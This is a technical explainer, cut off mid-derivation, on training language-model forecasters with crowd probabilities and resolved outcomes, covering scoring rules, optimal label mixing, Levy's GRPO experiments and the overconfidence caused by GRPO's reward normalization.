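# Training AI forecasters on crowd forecasts and resolved outcomes to outperform the crowd

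## What are crowd forecasts and resolved outcomes, and what does beating the crowd mean?

An AI forecaster is a language model that answers questions about the future with probabilities, usually after searching the news for evidence. Some questions will have answers within weeks, but many will not. *Less Noise, More Truth*, an overview from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events, gives the example of whether the United States and China will go to war before 2035. Other questions never receive an official answer because nobody has defined what would count as one. One example, from *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is whether ChatGPT has had a positive impact on English education.

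Training compares the model's answer with a target. The natural target is the resolved outcome, which is the official answer to the question, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. When a question has no outcome yet, trainers need a proxy label, a target that stands in for the outcome. They usually use a crowd forecast, which is a probability aggregated from many people. Crowd forecasts are available while a question is still open and have a good record, but they also contain the crowd's mistakes, which a model trained on them may learn.

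### How a crowd forecast arises

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. On Polymarket, which uses real money, the first price appears when one trader's offer for Yes and another's offer for No add up to $1, such as $0.60 and $0.40. The exchange converts that dollar into one Yes share and one No share. After that, the site displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are $0.34 and $0.40, the displayed price is $0.37, which people read as a 37% chance. When the gap exceeds ten cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, so the displayed probability can be out of date in a market with little trading.

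Economists have argued over whether a prediction market price should be read as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, model a trader with wealth y who believes the event has probability q and faces a price π. If the trader has logarithmic utility (each extra dollar matters less the richer one is), the trader buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, and sells when that number is negative. If wealth and belief are unrelated, purchases and sales balance only when π equals the average belief. If richer traders tend to hold higher or lower beliefs than others, the price is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, usually by little, and mostly when it is near $0 or $1. Charles Manski had earlier found, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, that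 if traders do not mind risk at all, the price only narrows their average belief to an interval centered on the price. Both analyses relate prices to what traders believe, and those beliefs can be wrong even on average.

Users of a forecasting platform submit probabilities, which the site pools, rather than trading. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In its example, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the crowd forecast is 70%. The next day Cedar joins with 20%, and the crowd forecast falls to 60%. Later Bailey withdraws and it falls to 50%, although no one has changed their mind and nothing has happened in the world. Other platforms pool forecasts differently. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of each forecaster's entries, while INFER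 gives more weight to people with good track records.

### One question from opening to resolution

The dataset that Halawi and colleagues assembled includes a Metaculus question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023.

| Date (2023) | Event | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 | SpaceX receives a launch license | |
| April 17 | A frozen valve stops a launch attempt; the question opens | 72.5% (first recorded) |
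| April 19 | An example of a forecast date | 68.8% (first that day) |
| April 20 | The question resolves Yes | 73.4% (last recorded) |
| April 30 | Planned closing date | |

Each percentage in the table is a snapshot, the crowd forecast the platform recorded at a particular time. The forecast date is the time at which a forecaster is supposed to be answering. Researchers can ask a model this question years later with a forecast date of April 19, but the model may then use only information available by that day. Any later information that reaches the model is leakage, which can make a poor forecaster look excellent.

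Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts remain unclear and annuls it when one of its assumptions fails. It scores neither kind. The questions in the collection of Halawi and colleagues took 42 days on average to resolve, so a trainer who waits for outcomes trains mostly on fairly short-term questions.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, averaged over questions. Lower is better. The last snapshot of the Starship question scores (0.734 − 1)² = 0.071, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the event's true probability is p. The expected Brier score is then

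p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when f equals p. A scoring rule is called proper when, as here, honest reporting gives the best expected score.

It is easy to invent an improper scoring rule by accident. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a false forecast of 5% scores 0.80. A model trained with this score as its reward would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

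The log score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. It penalizes confident misses far more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A related quantity, the log-odds of a probability p, is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. Researchers usually correct and combine forecasts on the log-odds scale because it spreads out differences between probabilities near 0 and 1.

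An invented example shows the scores at work.

| | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | 67% | 90% |
| Question 2 | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| Question 3 | No | 67% | 20% |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Mean log score | | −0.64 | −0.28 |

Forecaster A said 67% three times and two of the three events happened, so A was as well calibrated as possible on three questions. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. But A showed no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. B showed discrimination and scored better because of it. If B had said 1% on the second question, B's averages would have been 0.34 and −1.64, worse than A's on both measures. One confident miss can dominate the average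 when there are few questions, so comparisons between forecasters need many of them.

### How a language model forecasts and learns

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting agent as a system in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction about something not yet observed. Halawi and colleagues built a typical early one. A model reads the question and writes search queries, and a news service returns articles published before the forecast date. The system discards irrelevant articles and summarizes the rest. A model then writes out arguments for and against, weighs them, checks itself for over- or underconfidence and gives a probability. The system does this six times and takes a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme values. It was built on models of the GPT-4 generation. On questions that opened after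 the models' knowledge cutoff (the date after which their training data should contain nothing), it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best model without search and 0.149 for the crowd.

Training can change such a model in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights to make desired outputs more likely for given inputs. For example, the input might be a question with news summaries, and the output a piece of reasoning that ends in a probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and probability, a formula such as the negative Brier score assigns a reward, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Turtel and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on Polymarket outcomes improved a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.214 to 0.197, level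 with OpenAI's much larger o1. With either method, developers still have to choose where the target outputs or rewards come from.

### Why imitation stops at the crowd's errors

A model trained only on crowd forecasts learns the crowd's systematic errors. A crowd forecast can be written as c = p + b + e, where p is the probability the evidence supports, b is the crowd's systematic error on questions of that kind, and e is random noise that averages out to zero. With enough data, a model that minimizes its squared distance from c will settle on the average value of c for each kind of question, which is p + b. If a market prices remote events at 6% when only 3% of them happen, a model that imitates the market perfectly will also predict 6%, and more market data won't correct the error. Lee and colleagues also conclude that training on market predictions alone makes it hard to surpass the market.

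The imitator does not reproduce the noise, however, so its expected Brier score exceeds the unavoidable minimum by only b², while the crowd's exceeds it by b² plus the variance of e. An imitator can therefore beat the crowd slightly without training on any outcomes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the gain is 0.0025, which is small compared with a crowd score such as 0.149. The gain also depends on the model having all the information the crowd had. If it does not, the loss from the missing information may easily outweigh the gain.

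Psychologists knew about this effect long before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a standard personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 test scales, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas correlated with the diagnoses at .31 on average, compared with .28 for the psychologists themselves, because a formula applies the same weights to every patient while a person's judgment varies from day to day. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists and modeled the average, the model no longer had an advantage (.33, compared with .35 for the average itself), because averaging had already removed most of this noise.

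That second comparison more closely resembles a crowd forecast, and it suggests that the exception matters little when the crowd is large. The exception may matter more in thin markets or on questions with few forecasters, where one person joining or leaving changes the crowd forecast.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate chess models on the games of players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the researchers made the 1000 and 1300 models choose their most probable move almost every time, instead of sampling moves in proportion to their learned probabilities, both played at around 1500. This was in effect a majority vote among players who make different mistakes. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less diversity in its data. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the method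 works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Something similar applies to a language model that writes its forecast as text. A single sampled answer can reproduce the scatter of the crowd labels, and averaging several answers reduces that scatter but does not correct an error that most of the crowd shares.

Correcting an error the crowd shares requires information from outside the crowd. Resolved outcomes are the obvious source, although each one is very noisy evidence. In Goldberg's data, for example, a linear formula fitted to the true diagnoses correlated with them at .46, well above the .35 for the psychologists' pooled judgments. The .46 is slightly inflated because the formula was fitted and tested on the same patients.

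### What counts as beating the crowd

"Beating the crowd" can mean three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is being more accurate than a typical member of the crowd. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that the wisdom of crowds has usually meant that the aggregate is more accurate than its average member, or even than its best members. Under the Brier score, a simple mean forecast always scores at least as well as the members do on average, because their average score equals the score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If the question that Alex, Bailey and Cedar answered with 80%, 60% and 20% resolves Yes, their individual scores average 0.28, while their mean forecast of 53% scores 0.22. Real crowds often do much better than this minimum. In the ACX forecasting contest, which draws thousands of entrants, the pooled forecast of Metaculus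 finished in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, so a model could outperform nine in ten human forecasters there and still be less accurate than the crowd.

It is harder to be more accurate than the aggregate itself on the same questions at the same forecast dates, which is what most people mean by beating the crowd.

The most demanding claim is that the model beats the aggregate after recalibration, a transformation fitted on resolved questions that corrects systematic over- or underconfidence. If a crowd is consistently underconfident, one can multiply its log-odds by a constant greater than 1, which is called extremizing. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. Extremizing requires no AI and no knowledge of the individual question, so a model that beats only the raw aggregate may have learned only this adjustment. How much the adjustment helps depends on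 the crowd. Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which it extremized and weighted by forecasters' past performance. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the plain pooled forecast.

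## Which label teaches more, the crowd's probability or the outcome?

Crowd forecasts and outcomes are both imperfect labels, but a crowd forecast can be biased in the same direction across many questions, while errors in outcomes average out. If a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time and the crowd always puts it at 40%, the crowd's label is 10 percentage points too high every time. The outcome is further off on each question, 30 points too low when the answer is No and 70 too high when it is Yes, but these errors cancel out over many questions. Xu and colleagues write that rewards based on outcomes and on market prices "trade variance for bias".

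A single outcome carries little information about a probability. Suppose a trainer wants to know whether the true figure is 30% or 40%. A No multiplies the odds in favor of 30% by only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a Yes multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If 30% is correct, it takes about 140 outcomes on average to move from even odds to 20 to 1.

A single outcome is an equally poor measure of a forecaster's reasoning. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, collected 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 open Polymarket questions and checked the reasoning by hand for errors such as overstated evidence. Attempts with errors favored the correct outcome about as often as attempts without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from sound reasoning, but a model rewarded for each outcome would clearly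 have earned many rewards for bad arguments. Chai and colleagues therefore rewarded their own models for the quality of each research step, without using outcomes.

### The best mixture of the two labels

A trainer does not have to choose one label or the other. Suppose there are n questions with the same true probability p, the crowd forecasts p + b on each of them, and the outcomes are independent. The trainer gives each question the target

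λ × crowd forecast + (1 − λ) × outcome,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A model that minimizes its squared distance from these targets, and cannot tell the questions apart, will settle on their average. If ō is the share of questions that resolved Yes, the model's error is

λb + (1 − λ)(ō − p).

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages out to zero because ō is equal to p on average. The average of (ō − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, the variance of a mean of n yes-or-no outcomes. So

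expected squared error = λ²b² + (1 − λ)²p(1 − p)/n.

This is also the amount by which the model's expected Brier score exceeds the minimum that chance imposes. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight on the crowd:

λ = [p(1 − p)/n] / [b² + p(1 − p)/n].

With p = 0.30 and a crowd at 0.40, b² is 0.01 and p(1 − p) is 0.21.

| Similar questions (n) | Best weight on the crowd (λ) | Squared error, crowd alone | Squared error, outcomes alone | Squared error, best mixture |
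|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.0095 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 210 | 0.09 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

With one question the trainer should rely almost entirely on the crowd, and with 210 almost entirely on outcomes. In both cases, mixing the labels is barely better than using the better one alone. Mixing helps most with 21 questions, where the labels are equally good and their errors are unrelated, so averaging them halves the expected squared error.

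The crowd's probability and the outcome are equally good labels when n = p(1 − p)/b², where n is the number of questions, p is their true probability and b is the crowd's error. If the true probability is 30%, the crowd's advantage lasts for about 5 questions when its error is 20 points and 525 when its error is 2 points. Random scatter in the crowd's forecasts changes little. If they vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best weight on the crowd's forecast for a single question falls from 0.95 to 0.94.

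A fixed weight becomes a problem as data accumulates. With λ = 0.5, a model that trains on an unlimited number of these questions will settle on 35%, halfway between the truth and the crowd, and no further outcomes will move it. At n = 210 an equal mixture already has an expected squared error of 0.00275, almost three times that of outcomes alone. The trainer should therefore reduce the crowd's weight as similar questions resolve. (Trainers can build such a mixture into a loss or a reward in several ways.)

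In practice nobody knows b. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study the general problem, which also arises when combining a small randomized medical trial with a much larger set of observational data. Their formula for the best weight reduces to the one above when the crowd's error is constant. They note that no method of choosing the weight can beat the unbiased estimate for every possible size of bias. The natural estimate of the bias is the crowd forecast minus the average outcome, which is at least as noisy as the average outcome itself.

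In the example with 21 questions, the average outcome has a standard error of 10 points, equal to the bias the trainer is trying to measure. If the trainer estimates the bias from those same 21 outcomes and puts the estimate into the formula, the expected squared error is about 0.008. That is a fifth lower than with either label alone, while knowing the bias would halve the error.

Rough knowledge of the bias from another source, such as the crowd's record on older questions, is more useful. A trainer who believes the bias is 5 or 20 points when it is really 10 still reduces the error to 0.0068. Biases of intermediate size are the most dangerous. In one simulation by Oberst and colleagues, where both estimates were equally noisy, this kind of mixture beat the unbiased estimate when the bias was below about two standard errors. It did worst when the bias was roughly three to five standard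 errors, large enough to do harm but still hard to detect.

### What counts as a similar question

No two real questions have exactly the same probability for exactly the same reasons. Lee and colleagues give the example of US presidential elections, which happen only every four years. Elections in other countries add some evidence, but their circumstances differ. For a model that generalizes, n is therefore the number of outcomes it effectively averages when it learns something it will apply to a new question, rather than the number of near-identical questions.

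When ordinary linear regression fits a formula with k adjustable weights to N outcomes, noise in the outcomes gives the fitted predictions an average variance of k/N times the variance of one outcome. The ratio N/k then plays the role of n. With 2,100 resolved questions, a recalibration formula with two weights has an n of 1,050, while a formula with 100 weights for different topics and circumstances has an n of 21. The same dataset can therefore be large enough to show that forecasts are generally too close to 50% but too small to show how often a particular kind of trade negotiation succeeds. Counting weights does not work for a language model, which has billions of them and starts training with a great deal of knowledge. Outcomes are still most useful for teaching it broad lessons, and crowd forecasts for teaching it details that few resolved questions share.

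Trainers can also group questions explicitly. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, observe that rewards based on single outcomes should produce calibrated forecasts but make calibration worse in practice. Their alternative, as Xu and colleagues describe it, is to base the reward on how often events happened in comparable situations. This removes much of the noise, but some remains because each group contains a limited number of cases.

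Larger groups have a different drawback. If half the questions in a group have a true probability of 10% and half have 50%, the group's average outcome will approach 30%, which is 20 points off for every question. A crowd that distinguishes the two kinds of question but is off by 10 points on each gives better labels, with a squared error of 0.01 compared with 0.04.

The outcomes may also depend on one another. A single court ruling or a fall in the stock market can decide dozens of questions at once. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

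p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n,

which never falls below ρp(1 − p). In the example, a correlation of 0.1 puts the minimum at 0.021, about twice the crowd's squared error of 0.01. Under these conditions outcomes alone would never catch up with the crowd, no matter how many questions the trainer added from the same period. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that learn to predict economic indicators during a boom and then have to forecast a downturn. The value of n therefore depends on how many separate periods and causes the questions cover, and a dataset of 100,000 questions from a few months may contain much less evidence than its size suggests.

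### Lee and colleagues' event network

Lee and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a small model of how an event unfolds. In December someone asks whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June. In February the company will run an initial test, which may succeed or fail, and the final result will follow in March. Three probabilities describe the process:

- π is the probability that the test succeeds.
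- β is the probability of final success after a successful test.
- α is the probability of final success after a failed test.

The correct forecast in December, which Lee and colleagues call the hidden probability, is

(1 − π)α + πβ.

If, for illustration, π and β are both 50% and α is 10%, the hidden probability is 30%. A crowd that wrongly gives the test a 75% chance of success but gets everything else right will forecast 40%. So will a crowd that judges the test correctly but believes β is 70%. A trainer who sees only the crowd's final number cannot tell which mistake the crowd made.

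In the simulation, Lee and colleagues repeated such an event N times and recorded the crowd's December forecast and the outcome each time. They added two kinds of error to the crowd's estimates of α, β and π, one that the forecasters shared and one that varied randomly with who took part. For three combinations of these errors, they measured how far the average of the N forecasts and the average of the N outcomes each were from the hidden probability.

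The average crowd forecast was closer to the hidden probability than the average outcome was when N was small. As N grew, the average outcome became the closer of the two, and this happened at a smaller N when the shared error was larger. This agrees with the formula above, in which the two are equally close at N = p(1 − p)/b². Lee and colleagues also simulated a crowd forecast made after the test, which can be a better label than either under some conditions. They recommend crowd forecasts when the training data contains few similar questions and outcomes when it contains many, and suggest that using both may sometimes be better.

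Lee and colleagues chose the error sizes to illustrate different cases and did not estimate them from real markets. They did not train a model, and every repetition used the same event, so they did not have to solve the difficult problem of deciding which questions are similar. The simulation therefore gives good reason to expect a crossover but does not show whether a real training set lies before or after it.

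### Levy's experiments with both labels

In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained language models on each kind of label and concluded that market prices work much better than outcomes. Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, usually 16 in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

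Levy began with an artificial task for which the true probabilities were known. The task used problems with answers between 25 and 75 from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on them in three ways. In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. In the randomized version, Levy replaced each correct answer with a label of either 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. A problem whose answer was 60, for example, had a 60% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. In the third version, the model was rewarded only for using the right format.

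Levy then measured how often the models gave the original answer. The regular version reached about 75% and the format-only version about 67.5%. The randomized version varied with the coin flips, coming close to the regular version in one early run and to the format-only version in another. Over repeated runs, it averaged about 65% after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Levy concluded that the noise in the labels was usually harmful, and that exact probabilities allow training orders of magnitude faster.

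The gap between the randomized and regular versions is clear, at about four standard deviations. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the randomized version was only one standard deviation below the format-only version. The test was also strict, giving no credit to a model that answered 58% when the true probability was 60%, although that error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Most importantly, the regular labels were exact probabilities, which real crowds do not provide. In the formula, b was zero, so the best weight on such a label is 1 for any number of questions. The experiment measured the effect of noise, but it could not show whether noisy outcomes are worse than a biased crowd.

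For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume. Another AI system, from the search company Perplexity, wrote a short news summary for each question, and the current market price served as the label. Models of three sizes went through the questions once, and Levy used the last 128 as a test, since the models had not seen them before. If the market price is q and the model's forecast is f, the score is

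q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores −0.693. Levy ran each size twice and compared the results with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received the same summaries but no additional training.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 ± 0.023 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.975 ± 0.035 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
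| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.995 ± 0.148 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 ± 0.10 | |

All three small models started worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, and on average all three ended up ahead of Claude. Larger models did not do better after training, and the best and worst single runs both came from the largest size. Levy's explanation was that the summaries limited the information available to any model. One summary wrongly stated that a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already resolved Yes, and the trained model answered 100% when the market was at 0.6%. When Levy supplied longer summaries, the trained models improved somewhat, but Claude improved much more.

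In a note added in October 2026, Levy checked whether the summaries revealed the market prices. Four of the 512 short summaries contained the exact price or a close one. Levy calculated that these could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, compared with an actual gap of 0.2 to 0.3. Even if all four had been among the 128 test questions, the limit would be 0.16, so leaked prices do not explain the result.

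The result shows that a small model can learn to agree with a market, but it cannot show that a model has beaten one. The score is highest when the model's forecast equals the market's probability, so any disagreement lowers it, even when the model is right. If the market says 40% and the true probability is 30%, a model that copies the market scores −0.673 and a model that answers 30% scores −0.696. The more accurate model scores slightly below a forecaster who always says 50%. To find out whether a model was better than the market, Levy would have had to wait for the questions to resolve and score both against the outcomes.

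Some of the improvement may also have come from the models learning to give low probabilities in general. Many popular Polymarket questions concern unlikely events, such as a particular candidate winning a crowded race. If the average price in the test were 10%, a model that answered 10% every time would score −0.325, about as well as the trained models. Comparing the trained models' scores with that of the best constant answer would show how much they had learned about individual questions.

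Levy's attempt to train on real outcomes failed. The training data were resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, and all of the questions were created after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models could request up to five passages from a version of Wikipedia that predated the forecast. They consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributed this to outcomes being too noisy for efficient training at that scale.

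Noise does not fully explain this result. Unless Yes and No were almost equally common, the model could have improved on 50% by learning the overall share of questions that resolve Yes. If that share was 40%, answering 40% every time would have scored 0.24. A few hundred outcomes are enough to estimate the share to within two or three percentage points, because every question contributes to the estimate. The model did not learn even this, which suggests that something else went wrong in training.

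The two experiments with real questions differed in more than their labels. The successful one used Polymarket questions and ready-made news summaries, while the unsuccessful one used questions from other sites and had small models search old versions of Wikipedia for evidence. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same questions and evidence, change only the label, and score both versions on later outcomes.

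### How the training algorithm distorted outcome rewards

In the October 2026 note, Levy also acknowledges that a flaw in GRPO weakens the results based on outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had identified the flaw in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division makes forecasts overconfident when the outcome depends on chance.

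For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, the model gives a group of two answers, 70% and 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the 90% answer is 0.04 above the group's average. If it does not happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, so the 90% answer is 0.16 below the average.

| Signal for the answer of 90% | Event happens (70% of cases) | Event does not happen (30% of cases) | Average |
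|---|---|---|---|
| Before dividing | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training correctly favors 70%, because the rare but large penalty for answering 90% outweighs the frequent small gains. In a group of two, the division makes every gain and loss the same size. Training then favors 90% because it is closer to the outcome more often, and it would favor 99% over 90% for the same reason.

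The distortion is milder in larger groups but has the same direction. Let r₁ and r₀ be the rewards that a given answer would receive after Yes and after No, μ₁ and μ₀ the average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected signal is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀.

When most of the model's answers are above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for being wrong more than the gain for being right. The answers become more extreme, which widens the difference between σ₀ and σ₁ and strengthens the effect. Bereket and Leskovec derived this for a reward based on the log score and found the same pattern with the Brier score.

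They first tested the explanation on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A very simple model was trained on one outcome per question and assigned each category a probability between 1% and 99%. With standard GRPO, it assigned 1% to every category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% to every category above. Without the division, its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.239 to 0.002. Each category had about 500 questions, so n was large and outcomes alone were enough.

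The second test used a language model with 4 billion parameters and data from laboratory experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in cells. On genes left out of training, standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, had a calibration error of 0.292, compared with 0.036 when the division was removed. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't use this division reached 0.038 and 0.040. Removing the division also improved discrimination slightly. It hardly changed the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%, so that measure alone would not have revealed the poor calibration.

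The flaw distorted only the outcome side of Levy's comparison. When the label is a market price, chance plays no part in the reward, and the best answer in a group is always the one closest to the price. Dividing all the rewards by the same number does not change that. With outcomes as labels, however, the division favors exaggerated forecasts. It would likewise have affected the randomized version of the arithmetic task but not the regular one. Some of the loss that Levy attributed to noise, including the small drop below the format-only version, may therefore have come from the algorithm.

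However, the flaw does not explain why the models trained on real outcomes settled on 50%. Near 50%, the standard deviations after Yes and after No are about equal, so the division causes little distortion, and once the answers move away from 50%, it pushes them further away. Levy's results do not show whether the cause was the difficulty of finding useful evidence in Wikipedia, the limited ability of small models, or some other part of the set-up.

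Other experiments contradict the broader claim that outcomes are too noisy to train on. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several versions of a model, each trained with a different proper scoring rule as its reward. On 965 held-out questions, every version had a better Brier score and calibration than the original model. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket outcomes is another counterexample.

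Lee and colleagues warn that repeatedly training a model on the outcomes of the same questions may push its forecasts toward 0% or 100%. The model is then learning individual answers instead of averaging over similar questions. This brings n back to 1, where an outcome is the worst label available.

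## How can a training target or reward use both signals?

A trainer can use both crowd forecasts and outcomes to train a model that answers without seeing the crowd's forecasts. Such a model can also answer questions that no market or forecasting platform covers.

### Learning only from answers that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues used the crowd to choose which of their system's own answers a model should learn from. They ran the system on resolved training questions in 16 configurations, combining two sets of news articles, four prompts and two models (GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1). This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They then did the following with each answer:

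1. They kept it only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's.
2. They discarded it if its probability was more than 15 percentage points from the crowd forecast.
3. They averaged its probability with the crowd forecast and used the result as the training target.

They added the last two steps to prevent overconfidence. Only 13,253 answers, or 18%, remained, and because their budget was limited, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on just the 6,000 most recent. The training inputs contained the question and the news summaries but not the instructions on how to reason, so the model had to learn which kind of reasoning suited each question.

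Lee and colleagues describe the rule as accepting any forecast up to 15 points from the market in the direction of the outcome. Their description covers the first two steps but leaves out the averaging. If the crowd is at 60% and the event happens, an answer of 74% is accepted, but the model is trained to answer 67%, the average of the two. Because of this averaging, no target is more than 7.5 points from the crowd.

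The full system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 when it used only GPT-4 without fine-tuning, a difference of about two standard errors. The fine-tuned model alone scored 0.182. It was an older version of GPT-4 that had scored worse than the newer one without news or fine-tuning (0.219 compared with 0.208), so the training more than made up for that difference. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 0.183 after fine-tuning on all 13,253 answers. Halawi and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned on unfiltered answers, so some of the gain may have come from practice at writing forecasts from news summaries rather than from the comparison with the crowd.

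The filter also has a bias, which a small calculation reveals. Suppose the crowd forecast and the true probability are both 30%. If the event happens, only answers between 30% and 45% survive, and if it does not, only answers between 15% and 30%. If the surviving answers are spread evenly over each range, they average 37.5% in the first case and 22.5% in the second. With equal numbers of answers kept per question, the overall average is

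0.3 × 37.5% + 0.7 × 22.5% = 27%.

The crowd was exactly right, but the surviving answers are too low on average. Averaging them with the crowd forecast halves the error and gives a final target of 28.5%.

| Crowd forecast and true probability | Average surviving answer | Average training target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
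| 70% | 73.0% | 71.5% |

The filter pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, much like extremizing the crowd with a constant of about 1.1, because it ignores the size of the losses. In Brier score, an answer of 20% beats a crowd forecast of 30% by 0.05 when the event does not happen and loses by 0.15 when it does. If the true probability is 30%, the answer scores 0.01 worse than the crowd on average, but it passes the filter 70% of the time.

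With a crowd forecast c between 15% and 85% and a true probability p, the average surviving answer is

c + 0.075(2p − 1).

The adjustment depends only on whether the event is likely, not on whether the crowd's forecast is too high or too low. If the true probability is 30%, a crowd forecast of 40% gives an average target of 38.5%, which is slightly closer to the truth, but a crowd forecast of 20% gives an average target of 18.5%, which is further from it. The filter also fails when the crowd is badly wrong. If the crowd is at 60% and the true probability is 30%, the second step discards every answer near 30%.

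Averaging keeps these errors small. When the crowd is right, the bias adds at most about 0.0007 to the expected Brier score. The filter can do much more good than harm for a model that hedges, giving answers too close to 50%. For example, if the crowd and the truth are again at 30% but the model's answers are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, few answers are below 30%, so more pass the filter when the event happens than when it does not. The average target is about 32%, which is slightly too high but much closer to the truth than the model's original average of 50%.

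Halawi and colleagues' system rarely gave low probabilities on their validation questions. Most of its calibration error was underconfidence, which they suspected came from safety training. The system already included the fine-tuned model when they measured this, so the filter had not made it overconfident.

### Penalizing distance from the crowd

Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the usual outcome-based reward and adding a penalty for moving away from the market. They propose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but a squared distance shows the effect more simply. If the model's forecast is f, the outcome o and the crowd forecast c, the reward is

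−(f − o)² − κ(f − c)²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain f gives

−(1 + κ)(f − t)² + a term without f, where t = (o + κc)/(1 + κ).

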